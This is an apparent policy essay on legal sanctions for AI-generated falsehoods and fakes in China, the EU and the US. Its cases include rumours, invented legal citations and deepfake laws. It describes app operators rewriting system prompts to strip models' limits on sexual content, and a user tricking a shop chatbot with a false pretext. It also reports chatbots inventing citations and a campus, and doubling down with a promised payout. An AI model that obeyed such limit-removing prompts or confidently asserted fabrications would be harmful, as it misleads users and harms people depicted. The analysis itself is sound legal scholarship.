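In February 2025 several self-published accounts claimed that 5.2% of Chinese people born in the 1980s had died by 2024. They cited the national census, which dated from 2020 and couldn't support a figure for 2024. State television reported that the number probably came from an AI calculation error. Police detained three people to whom they traced the rumour and warned six others who had passed it on. Sixth Tone reported that the Cyberspace Administration later used the case to caution people against relying on unchecked AI output. This suggests the regulator didn't think the three had simply invented the number.

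The clearest case of a user believing false output comes from Shehong, in Sichuan province. A woman surnamed Dong had joined online groups whose members swapped tips on making money from AI-written articles. She earned 15 yuan in nearly a year of posting such material. She asked Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a recent news story about an act of bravery that was "true and based on verifiable evidence", with an "extremely sensational" headline. Doubao produced a story about a supermarket worker who disarmed a drunken man carrying a knife, and Dong posted it on Toutiao, a news platform that ByteDance also owns. The police found that no such attack had happened and that the post had caused panic. Jiang reported that they accepted that she believed the output but still gave her an administrative penalty.

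In the same month, authorities in Shanxi province publicised the case of an employee surnamed Zhao, who had used AI to fake an explosion and a badly burned worker at a workshop in Datong. Zhao also received an administrative penalty.

| Case | What the user did | Did the user know it was false? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gansu train crash, 2023 | Posted ChatGPT versions of one story from 21 accounts | Yes | Criminal compulsory measures |
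| Shaoxing fire, 2023 | Made AI videos for profit through a company | Yes | 13 months in prison for each of two people |
| Death rate, 2025 | Posted a figure that AI had probably miscalculated | Unclear | Three people detained, six warned |
| Shehong knife attack, 2026 | Posted a story that Doubao had invented | No, according to police | Administrative penalty |
| Datong explosion, 2026 | Invented an accident and illustrated it with AI | Yes | Administrative penalty |

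Belief in the story seems to have had little effect on whether the police acted. They imposed the same kind of sanction on Dong, who believed her story, and Zhao, who made one up. Dong may still have received a lighter penalty, because the police can vary the length of detention and the fine. Cases went to the criminal courts because of their scale and organisation and the disorder that followed.

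That doesn't fit easily with a rule aimed at people who disrupt public order on purpose. The best defence of the police is that Dong's mistake wasn't an honest one in the ordinary sense, because she posted for money, asked for sensation as well as truth, and didn't check whether anyone had pulled a knife in her own county. She was more careless than deceived, but carelessness is still different from dishonesty. A warning and the loss of her account would probably have stopped her, since nobody would risk much to protect an income of 15 yuan a year.

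### The EU leaves private users to national law

Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts individuals from the obligations of deployers when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The definition of a deployer in Article 3(4) also excludes such use, as the text consolidated by Osborne Clarke shows. A private person in the EU who posts a fake image of a flood for fun therefore doesn't have to disclose under the Act that AI made it. The company that provides the image editor keeps its duties, and other laws still apply to both.

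The word "purely" could be hard to apply. Dong posted to earn money but made almost none, so a European regulator could plausibly classify her either way. The man in Hunan who made more than 100 false refund claims and resold the fruit was running something close to a business. A national authority would have to decide when a hobby becomes a business, probably in cases involving too little money for it to want to pursue.

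Whether a private user can be sanctioned depends on national law, which varies. France's 1881 press law fines people who publish, in bad faith, false news that disturbs public peace or could disturb it. Since 2024, French criminal law has also prohibited publishing an AI-made image or voice of a real person without consent, unless the content is obviously AI-made or carries a notice. In 2025, Italy made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices of people without their consent if this causes them unjust harm. The French and Italian rules on likeness would not apply to a fake picture of a burning hospital that shows nobody's face, but the French rule on false news might.

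EU lawmakers have required common criminal rules only for more serious conduct. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, gives member states until 14 June 2027 to criminalise publishing real intimate images online without the person's consent. They must also criminalise producing or altering material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activity, and then publishing it without consent. Both offences require that the conduct be likely to cause the person serious harm. Member states must also criminalise threats to do either in order to coerce someone, as well as cyberstalking, cyber harassment and online incitement to violence or hatred. The offences protect anyone, and the maximum sentence for publishing such images must be at least a year in prison.

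The directive covers publishing a fake, but not making one and keeping it private. Because the fake must depict sexually explicit activity, the directive would probably also exclude many of the bikini pictures that X users requested from Grok.

### American criminal law and the first conviction

The Take It Down Act also punishes users and, like the EU directive, defines the harm narrowly. Its criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent. A forgery is an image, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. Prosecutors must also prove that the image isn't a matter of public concern, that the person depicted didn't voluntarily expose in public what it shows, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three when the victim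 is a child.

Strahler became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. From December 2024 to June 2025 he had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images, and sent fake sexual videos of one of them to her colleagues. He also made and posted sexual images of boys from his community. Besides the charge under the Act, he was charged with two counts of cyberstalking and one relating to child abuse material, according to Court Watch. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That sentence covers all his crimes, so it gives almost no guidance on how a court would treat someone who posted one forged image.

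Strahler was also easier to catch than usual. He targeted former partners, telephoned them and named their home addresses, and local police took the first reports before the FBI became involved. Someone who digitally undresses a stranger in a photograph and posts the image anonymously leaves investigators much less evidence. *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (Michigan Public, 2026) cites experts who say such cases are getting harder to prosecute. Federal prosecutors in New York have since announced two more arrests, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

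### Lawyers who filed invented citations

American courts have punished users of AI most often for relying on it carelessly. These users are usually lawyers or people representing themselves. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and people cite them in filings without looking them up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

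The database has grown quickly, reaching 2,203 court matters worldwide by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real decision for a claim it doesn't support, which is harder to spot than a made-up one.

The database's 2,203 entries include sanctions, but also warnings and decisions in which a court only found that someone had relied on invented material. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyer entries and a fine or an award of costs in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204.38.

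In these cases courts sanction the user because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whether they came from a junior colleague, a search engine or a chatbot. The court doesn't need to know which tool was used. In 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". The developer isn't a party to the lawsuit and has made no promise to the court.

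Judges distinguish between the people involved. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them, $3,000. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A New York judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

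Candour has the largest effect on the sanction. In *Mata* the judge punished the lawyers mainly for standing by the fake cases after someone had challenged them. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. American judges treat people fooled by a chatbot more leniently than people who try to hide the mistake, a distinction that is much harder to see in the Chinese cases.

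Whether the original mistake deserves a penalty depends on how easy it was to avoid. Lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known that AI could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats these errors as a foreseeable engineering risk rather than random glitches. If the risk is foreseeable, neither the professional nor the developer can claim to have been surprised.

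In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the citations in the responses. GPT-3.5 invented around a quarter of its citations. The best version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 has almost an even chance of containing at least one fake, so nobody should file such a brief without checking it.

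Users also get little warning of a wrong answer, because the models sound confident whether or not they are right. Demir tested six language models on multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided, and removed the right answer from some of the questions. When no listed answer was correct and the models could say so, they still picked one 38% to 86% of the time.

A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can easily check a case, but for someone without a lawyer, checking can be expensive or impossible. Liu and colleagues point out that in Canada a free public database covers the courts, so anyone can look up a case, whereas American litigants often can't. A $3,000 fine therefore makes sense for a law firm but may be wrong for a tenant fighting an eviction. A warning and a chance to correct the filing would suit the tenant better, at least the first time.

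### What the First Amendment rules out

American governments have much less power over what people tell the public than courts have over what people file with them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law used to prosecute a man who had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. The justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning but agreed that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Governments may still punish false statements that do a recognised kind of harm, as in fraud, defamation and perjury. A faked refund photograph is an attempt to get money by deception, so a prosecution would raise no serious free-speech problem.

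Rumours are harder to punish. In *People v. Burwell* (2020), a New York appeals court threw out a student's convictions under a state law on false reports for tweeting that she had suffered a racist attack on a bus. The court required proof of specific harm, or a great likelihood of it, and held that general concern among readers was not enough. On that reasoning, a picture like Niu's, which people forwarded and commented on, might escape punishment, but one that sent fire engines to the hospital probably wouldn't.

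California tried to go further for elections with a 2024 law, AB 2839, that barred people from knowingly distributing, with malice, materially deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. Candidates, officials and anyone who received the material could sue. The law exempted labelled parody, but the label had to be so large that it could overwhelm the joke. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez, a federal district judge in Sacramento, blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it restricted speech because of its content and went much further than necessary, since the state could rely on existing law and on candidates' own replies.

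Lawmakers can draw a fairly practical line from these cases. American law allows sanctions against users who deceive someone for gain, harm an identifiable person, or break a duty they owe to a court. A general offence of spreading AI rumours, like the one Chinese police enforce every week, would almost certainly fail under American law.

### Does punishing users deter?

The number of cases of lawyers filing invented citations kept rising after *Mata*, even though lawyers ought to be the easiest users to deter. They sign their names, have assets and a licence to lose, and face opponents with every reason to check their work. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and quoted judges who said that lighter sanctions had failed to stop the conduct. Liu and colleagues call sanctions reactive and unevenly applied.

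A rising count can't prove that sanctions fail, because AI use was also rising and newer models put more citations in each document. The speed of the increase is more informative. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases to 690 between June and December 2025, or not quite three new cases a day. The database then reached 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, about five a day in both periods, so the rate has stopped rising. Sanctions may be starting to work, but Charlotin may also have reached the limit of what one person can record, or courts may have stopped writing about each case. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many filings used AI and weren't caught.

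The Chinese figures are even weaker evidence about deterrence, since the ministry chooses which cases to publish and when. Dong's case is more informative. By the rule from the economics of deterrence, her gain of 15 yuan should have been easy to outweigh. Even if she had put the risk of being caught at 1%, any penalty she considered worse than losing 1,500 yuan would have been enough to deter her, and several days in detention is surely worse than that. But users respond to the risk they perceive, and the police reported that Dong assumed nothing would happen to her, even after three years of publicised cases.

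This suggests making detection visible before raising penalties. Platforms banned the accounts in the 25 flood cases that the ministry published on 13 July, according to Beijing News' *公安机关严厉打击编造传播涉汛涉灾网络谣言* (2026). A quick ban is a fitting penalty, since Zhejiang police found that nearly all the people they had punished wanted views and followers.

### The danger to true reports

Critics of rumour offences object that they also silence people who are telling the truth. The best-known example is from Wuhan, where police announced on 1 January 2020 that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about a pneumonia outbreak. A doctor who heard this would have had good reason to keep quiet. Two days later, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with what looked like SARS. The patients had Covid-19, which is caused by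 a closely related virus. Li died of it that February, and the police withdrew the reprimand after a national investigation.

China's Supreme People's Court replied to this objection later that January in a commentary on its social media account. The commentary said the public might have been better off if people had believed the rumour and started wearing masks. It argued that the police should tolerate broadly accurate information if the person who posted it meant no harm and did none. The principle is sound, but it leaves the judgement to the police, who have to make it early, when nobody knows what is true.

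AI fakes weaken the objection in one respect. Li was describing patients, while Niu made up an event, and punishing people for inventing events they know didn't happen puts no honest witness at risk. Cases between the two are harder. After a reservoir burst in Guangxi in July 2026, drones lifted stranded villagers to safety one at a time. An AI picture of a drone carrying a rescuer and a villager together went viral, and some of the people who reposted it left out the AI label. Zhu Wei, a colleague of Guo's, argued that even a romantic invention like this makes its publisher responsible, because it wears down trust in the rescue. But penalising someone for exaggerating a rescue that took place would discourage ordinary talk about disasters more than it would protect anyone.

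Heavy sanctions can also put people off using AI for good purposes. Liu and colleagues warn that self-represented litigants, who have the most to gain from cheap legal help, may give up on AI if they face large fines and cannot reliably check its answers.

Drafters can avoid most of this by reserving detention, prosecution and heavy fines for users who knew their content was false, and only when it caused harm or was likely to. That rule would have exempted Li Wenliang and still covered Hong and the Shaoxing company. Careless users should first face a correction, a warning or a temporary ban, with fines for professionals who had the means to check. One drawback is that some liars will claim they believed the chatbot. The police in Shehong could test that claim because they had Dong's prompts, including her request for a true story.

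## When to sanction the deployer or the platform

In the Shehong case, ByteDance ran both the chatbot that invented the knife attack and the site where Dong posted it. More often, the deployer and the platform are separate businesses.

A deployer decides what the model is for. It writes the *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that customers normally never see. It also chooses the audience, the price and which functions to switch on. A developer that hosts the model receives the system prompt with every request, but it serves many businesses and may never read the prompt. The deployer knows whether it is running a film studio or a news site, so it knows whether a picture of a burning hospital is likely to be fiction. It also earns fees from whatever its customers do with the service, including misuse.

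A platform usually can't tell which tool a user chose or what the user typed, but it knows how far a picture has spread, who has complained and what else the account has posted. It can delete the picture, stop recommending it or close the account, even when nobody can find the person who made it. A platform could have taken down the Lancaster bridge picture without knowing its origin. But platforms earn money from attention, so they have a financial reason to leave a convincing fake picture of a flood up until somebody objects.

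### The Alien Chat case

In May 2023 two people in Shanghai created Alien Chat, an app that offered young people intimate companionship with AI characters. They had no model of their own, so they connected the app to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. App stores offered it from June, and the operators promoted it with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. Police arrested the pair in April 2024 after a user reported the app. By then it had more than 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, or about 150 yuan each.

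The two operators rewrote the system prompt to get around the foreign models' limits on sexual content. Zhang reported that the trial court pointed to instructions that permitted explicit sexual content and freed the model from moral and legal limits. The operators reviewed the characters' background stories but not the conversations between users and the model.

Investigators picked 150 paying users at random and collected 12,495 pieces of their chats. A police appraisal classed 3,618 of these (29%) as obscene, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users (94%), so they weren't the work of a few people tricking the app, and sexual conversation looks like a large part of what customers were paying for. The sample left out users who didn't pay, who may have behaved differently.

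In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both operators of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The defence argued that the app was running before China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court replied that the two worked in the industry, knew about the rules and still carried out no assessment. The court also relied on those rules to hold that a company offering an AI service is responsible for the output as its producer.

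The argument on appeal was about causation. The trial court had found that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without the repeated changes to the prompt. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the operators, said that the client had only wanted a livelier and more emotional companion. Zhou told the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*) that foreign models of that period tended to produce sexual replies anyway, and that users had steered the chats in that direction. Zhou asked the appeal court to hear AI experts and to allow experiments to test whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornography. The judges seemed open to experts but wanted to consider whether they had enough authority, and in January 2026 they adjourned.

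"Necessarily" is too strict a test, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A fairer test would be to send the customers' messages to the same model with and without the rewritten prompt, and compare how many replies were obscene. If removing the prompt cut the share from 29% to 2%, the operators would have caused nearly all the obscene replies. If the share fell only to 25%, Zhou would have a strong point about the model and its users.

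The appeal court heard the case again in May and gave judgment on 3 December 2026. It left both prison terms unchanged but altered the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials, Beijing News reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026). The police had detained one of the operators for producing, prosecutors then charged disseminating, and the trial court went back to producing because it accepted that one-to-one chats were not really dissemination. China's obscenity offences date from a time when one person made a film or a book and another sold copies. Neither "producing" nor "disseminating" fits Alien Chat very well, because it wrote new text for each customer in private.

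### Changing a safe tool

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has since heard a clearer case. Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large Chinese games company, and five others bypassed a model's built-in limits on sexual content and opened a paid service on a foreign platform in January 2025. Customers chose a character, chatted with it and spent points on pictures. The service made more than 370,000 still images and took about 170,000 yuan, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). More than 9,000 of the 12,500 stills that investigators sampled were obscene. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

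The defendants pointed out that customers had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said the six defendants had turned a general tool into one dedicated to obscene material, and that "technological neutrality" did not excuse crime.

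The principle in both cases is that a deployer who deliberately changes a safe tool so that it enables abuse should answer for the abuse, even though users type the requests. Sanctioning the deployer also costs less. Pursuing 24,000 Alien Chat customers for 150 yuan's worth of conversation each would have been very expensive. If the trial court was right about the prompt, the two operators could have prevented most of the obscene output by deleting a few sentences from it. The models' developers were abroad and had already built in the limits that the operators removed.

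Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned punishing the operators when nobody had charged the users, arguing that the operators had supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. His argument is good for anyone who offers a general tool unchanged, but weaker for people who rewrote the tool's instructions to get a particular result and sold subscriptions to it.

Erotic chat between an adult and software is also largely lawful in Europe and the United States, so drafters there would want to adopt the principle but not the offence. The principle would better suit an app that rewrote a general image editor's instructions to produce fake photographs of rotten fruit for refund claims.

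Neither case supports prison for a deployer that merely failed to foresee a trick. Zhou argued that the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to fix the app, and for a careless start-up that would usually be enough. China now has rules that allow a more graduated approach. Five agencies issued measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, on AI services that imitate people and build emotional ties (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the measures for not making clear enough whom they regulate, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

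### The American 48-hour rule

American federal law puts a removal duty on platforms only for intimate images. Under Section 3 of the Take It Down Act, the person pictured, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed written request. It must identify the image, include information for finding it, state in good faith that the person didn't consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform has 48 hours from receiving the request to remove the image and any known identical copies. The FTC (2026) began enforcing this on 19 May 2026 and also takes complaints about platforms that provide no way to make a request.

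"Known identical copies" is a narrow phrase. Platforms can find identical files with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and delete them all at once. But a new fake of the same person is not a copy, so the victim has to send another request. This was less of a problem when making a fake took an evening, but someone using an image tool can now produce fifty different ones in the time it takes to fill in the form.

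The duty covers services open to the public that either mainly provide a forum for users' content or publish, curate, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The week before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Apple, Discord and the dating company Match Group. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think the test applies to each service separately, so one forum can bring a company under the duty even if its main business is something else.

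The day after enforcement began, the FTC's consumer protection director signed a warning letter sent to a dozen "nudify" services, which alter photographs to make people appear nude. The FTC (2026) wrote that its staff had reason to believe each recipient was a covered platform and had failed to give people a way to request removal. It asked for a reply within 48 hours and mentioned civil penalties, but added that the letter was not a formal finding.

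It is doubtful that the Act covers a tool that hosts nothing. A service that returns one picture to one customer and then deletes it is not a forum. The FTC's best argument is that such a service "makes available" intimate images as its regular business, since it sells nothing else. The Act's wording allows that reading, but the duty to remove images would then achieve very little, because the victim usually won't know the picture exists and the service has already deleted it. If the service keeps a gallery of its results, the rule works as Congress intended.

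A general image editor that users occasionally abuse falls outside both descriptions unless it is part of a site where people post, so the removal duty works poorly against tools. Minnesota's law against nudification technology avoids this gap by regulating the tool itself, but that approach has drawn a constitutional challenge from xAI.

### Notice and action in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, including defamation and fraud, and sets no fixed deadline for acting on it. A *host*, meaning a service that stores information its users provide, isn't liable for that information as long as it doesn't know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor everything users post.

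Hosts must give everyone an easy way to report illegal content. A proper notice gives the exact location of the material, explains why it is illegal and normally includes the sender's name and email address. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide promptly and fairly, and give reasons to a user whose post it removes. A notice about a fake hospital fire may lead to no action, because in many member states a harmless false rumour isn't illegal.

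Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have wider duties. Each year they must assess the serious risks their service creates, including risks that lawful content poses to public security and public debate. They must then reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Regulators judge how well the whole system works, so no one has to prove that a particular post did damage. According to USALI's *This Week in Asian Law*, the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million, only the second penalty under the Act, after tests found unsafe chargers and baby toys on sale. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service.

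The hosting exemption has limits. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Romanian classified-ads site where someone had posted an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that the site was responsible under data protection law and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid that responsibility. It also held that the site should have checked advertisements containing such sensitive information before publishing them.

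Technology companies that know about abuse and let it continue may also face criminal charges. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes a study, prompted by cases like Grok's, which found that German law allows such charges.

A chatbot's own output probably doesn't count as hosted content. The exemption covers information "provided by" a user, and the user provides only the request, while the company's system produces the answer. If the user then posts the answer on a social network, it becomes information the user provided, and the network can claim the exemption. Grok is harder to classify because its own account posts its replies on X. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop repeating a false claim that Grok had posted about a campaign group's funding, which makes sense only if the claim counted as xAI's own statement.

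One argument against sanctioning the deployer or platform is that the user may have supplied almost everything that matters. Someone who pastes a libel into a chatbot and asks it to correct the spelling has provided the libel in any ordinary sense. Courts may end up asking who contributed the unlawful part.

### A shop's chatbot

Suppose a garden centre's website has an assistant, built on another company's model, that shows customers how a plant would look on their patio. A user tells the assistant that a picture is for a school play and gets a realistic image of a named local councillor being arrested for theft, which never happened. The user then posts the image on a social network as real.

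The user is the main wrongdoer in all three systems. Defamation requires that someone other than the victim see the falsehood. The chatbot showed the picture only to the user, who already knew it was false, so the harm began when the user posted it.

In China the councillor could sue the user for damage to reputation and misuse of a likeness. The garden centre would count as a service provider because it offers generative AI to the public. If courts follow their copyright cases, its civil liability would depend on fault. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for infringing images but cleared the AI platform, which had a complaint channel and suitable terms of use (Chambers, *Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). In February 2024 a Guangzhou court had held a platform operator liable over pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. That operator had no complaint channel and had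 not warned its users (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). Once the councillor notified the social network, it would have to act or share liability for the additional harm.

In the EU, national defamation law applies to the user. The garden centre probably can't claim the hosting exemption for the picture, but the councillor would still need a ground in national law to hold it liable, such as carelessness or a failure to act after a complaint. The social network is protected until it receives a notice. In a 2019 case that an Austrian politician brought against Facebook, the Court of Justice also allowed national courts to order a host to remove posts with identical or equivalent content, which goes further than the American rule on identical copies.

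In the United States, the councillor is a public official and must prove that the defendant knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is easy to prove against the user and almost impossible to prove against the garden centre. Section 230 protects the social network, and the Take It Down Act doesn't apply because the picture isn't intimate. If nobody can identify the user, the councillor has no one to sue.

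| Party | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Liable | Liable under national law | Liable if the councillor proves knowledge or recklessness |
| Garden centre | Liable if at fault; the regulator can order changes | Probably no hosting exemption; liable only on a national ground | Almost certainly not liable |
| Social network | Must act on notice or share liability for further harm | Exempt until it knows, then must act | No duty to remove |

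The garden centre should be liable alongside the user if it told the model to ignore its limits because refusals annoyed customers. It would then have made the abuse possible, as the operators of Alien Chat did. A shop should also be liable if it receives the councillor's complaint and leaves the trick working for another month. Otherwise, a drafter should ask the shop for a complaint address and a prompt response. Both cost little, while predicting every trick could cost a small business more than the tricks would ever cost anyone.

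### False complaints

Fast removal invites people to complain about material they dislike. The Take It Down Act makes this easier than it needs to be, because it gives the person who posted the image no formal way to reply and sets no penalty for a false request. Its removal rules also lack the exception for matters of public concern that limits its criminal provisions. Platforms are protected from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk a penalty of up to $53,088 for wrongly keeping an image up. Even if only one request in a hundred were genuine, keeping everything up could cost an expected $531 a request. A cautious platform will therefore remove images before reviewing the requests, and may never review them.

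Copyright law offers some evidence of how often removal requests are flawed. American platforms have handled copyright removal requests since 1998, and *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million of them. About 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the work in question, and another 28% raised clear doubts about their validity. Software sent most of those requests, so complaints by individuals about intimate images may be more reliable.

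The best reply is that a wrongful removal is often cheaper than a delay, though only for some kinds of content. Let q be the share of complaints that are genuine, d the harm from leaving a genuine image up while the platform checks, and v the value lost when a lawful post is offline. Removing first is better when

q × d > (1 − q) × v

Suppose v is $20. If a day's delay in removing an intimate image does $500 of harm, removing first is right as long as more than about 4% of complaints are genuine. If a day's delay in removing a fake picture of a flooded car park does $10 of harm, about 67% must be genuine. The copyright study would imply that roughly a third of complaints are false if every doubtful request were wrong. At that rate, removing first would be clearly justified for intimate images, but its benefits and harms would roughly balance for the car park picture.

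Extending the 48-hour rule to every petty fake would therefore be a mistake. For intimate images, Congress could keep the deadline and copy the protections in the EU's Act, which lets users challenge a removal and requires platforms to suspend people who often send plainly unfounded notices. An appeal restores most of the value of a wrongly deleted holiday photograph, but much less of the value of a picture that exposes a candidate's misconduct two days before an election, so platforms should have a person review requests to remove that kind of material before acting on them.

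## When to sanction the developer: China and the EU

Alien Chat's operators bypassed limits that foreign developers had built into the models it used, so there was little reason to sanction those developers. Whether to sanction a developer is a harder choice when nobody has tampered with the model and an ordinary request produces a falsehood, a fake or an illegal copy. A developer can change its product for every user at once, but it rarely knows what each customer intends. Chinese regulators first made companies responsible for whatever their models produce, and Chinese courts have since reduced this to a duty of reasonable care. EU lawmakers have also made developers responsible for missing safeguards, but only for intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

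### The developer's duties in China

The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, put most duties on the *provider*. A provider is anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other businesses connect to. The company that trained a model and a start-up that built an app on it can therefore both be providers.

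Article 9 of the Measures makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. Other Chinese internet rules use that term for people who write and post things, so on a literal reading the provider is the author of everything its chatbot writes. Article 9 also requires the provider to sign an agreement with registered users setting out both sides' rights and duties.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activity, it must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep the records and report the user.

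Both of these duties start when the provider discovers the problem. When Niu asked for flames on a hospital, the operator of the mini-program probably couldn't tell that it was misuse, since a film student could have made the same request. Once someone complained or the police published the case, the operator would have known enough to act against the account.

The regulator's draft of April 2023 was stricter. It required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a bad output. The final version has no such deadline and requires only effective measures to "improve the accuracy and reliability" of the output.

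### The false campus and the promised 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot's company had trained the model and ran the app, so it was both developer and deployer. According to Sixth Tone, the chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong. After he pasted in details from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, but asked for only 9,999 yuan.

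The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. On 29 December 2025, the court announced that the judgment had taken effect, though some accounts date the ruling to January 2026.

The court rejected the man's simplest argument, that the company had to keep the chatbot's promise, for four reasons. An AI system isn't a person in law, so it can't make a promise or act as the company's agent. The company hadn't used the chatbot to communicate an offer of its own. Ordinary expectations gave the man no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot wrote. A shop that set up a chatbot to quote its refund policy would find it much harder to use this defence.

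The man also argued that the false answer had misled him and made him miss a chance to apply. The court first had to decide whether the chatbot was a product or a service, because strict liability would apply only to a product. It treated the chatbot as a service, partly because the Interim Measures call it one, so the man had to show that the company was at fault. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard to inspect it against. Its answers aren't usually highly dangerous, and the company can't sufficiently foresee or control each one. The court also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

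Xiao Wan (肖芄), who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, defended this approach. A conventional product has a fixed form and fairly fixed risks, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time and can't reproduce it exactly. Xiao thinks a fault test lets courts raise the standard of care as the technology improves.

In CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons set out the three duties the court applied, which differ in how much the law requires of the company.

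| Duty | What the court expected | What the company had done |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful content | Strict review | Not at issue, because the answer was wrong but lawful |
| Warnings | Prominent notice that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings on questions that affect safety | Put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window |
| Accuracy | Technical measures that are standard in the industry | Used several measures, including retrieval, which looks up documents before answering |

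The man also did not prove any loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. His claim would therefore have failed even if the company had been careless.

The court's point about control is true of a single answer but much weaker for answers in bulk. A developer can't predict which question will produce an invented campus, but it can measure how often such errors occur, as Liu and colleagues did for invented citations, and try to reduce them. A standard based on normal industry practice would also excuse carelessness if every company were careless. A court could avoid this by asking whether a better precaution was available at a reasonable cost.

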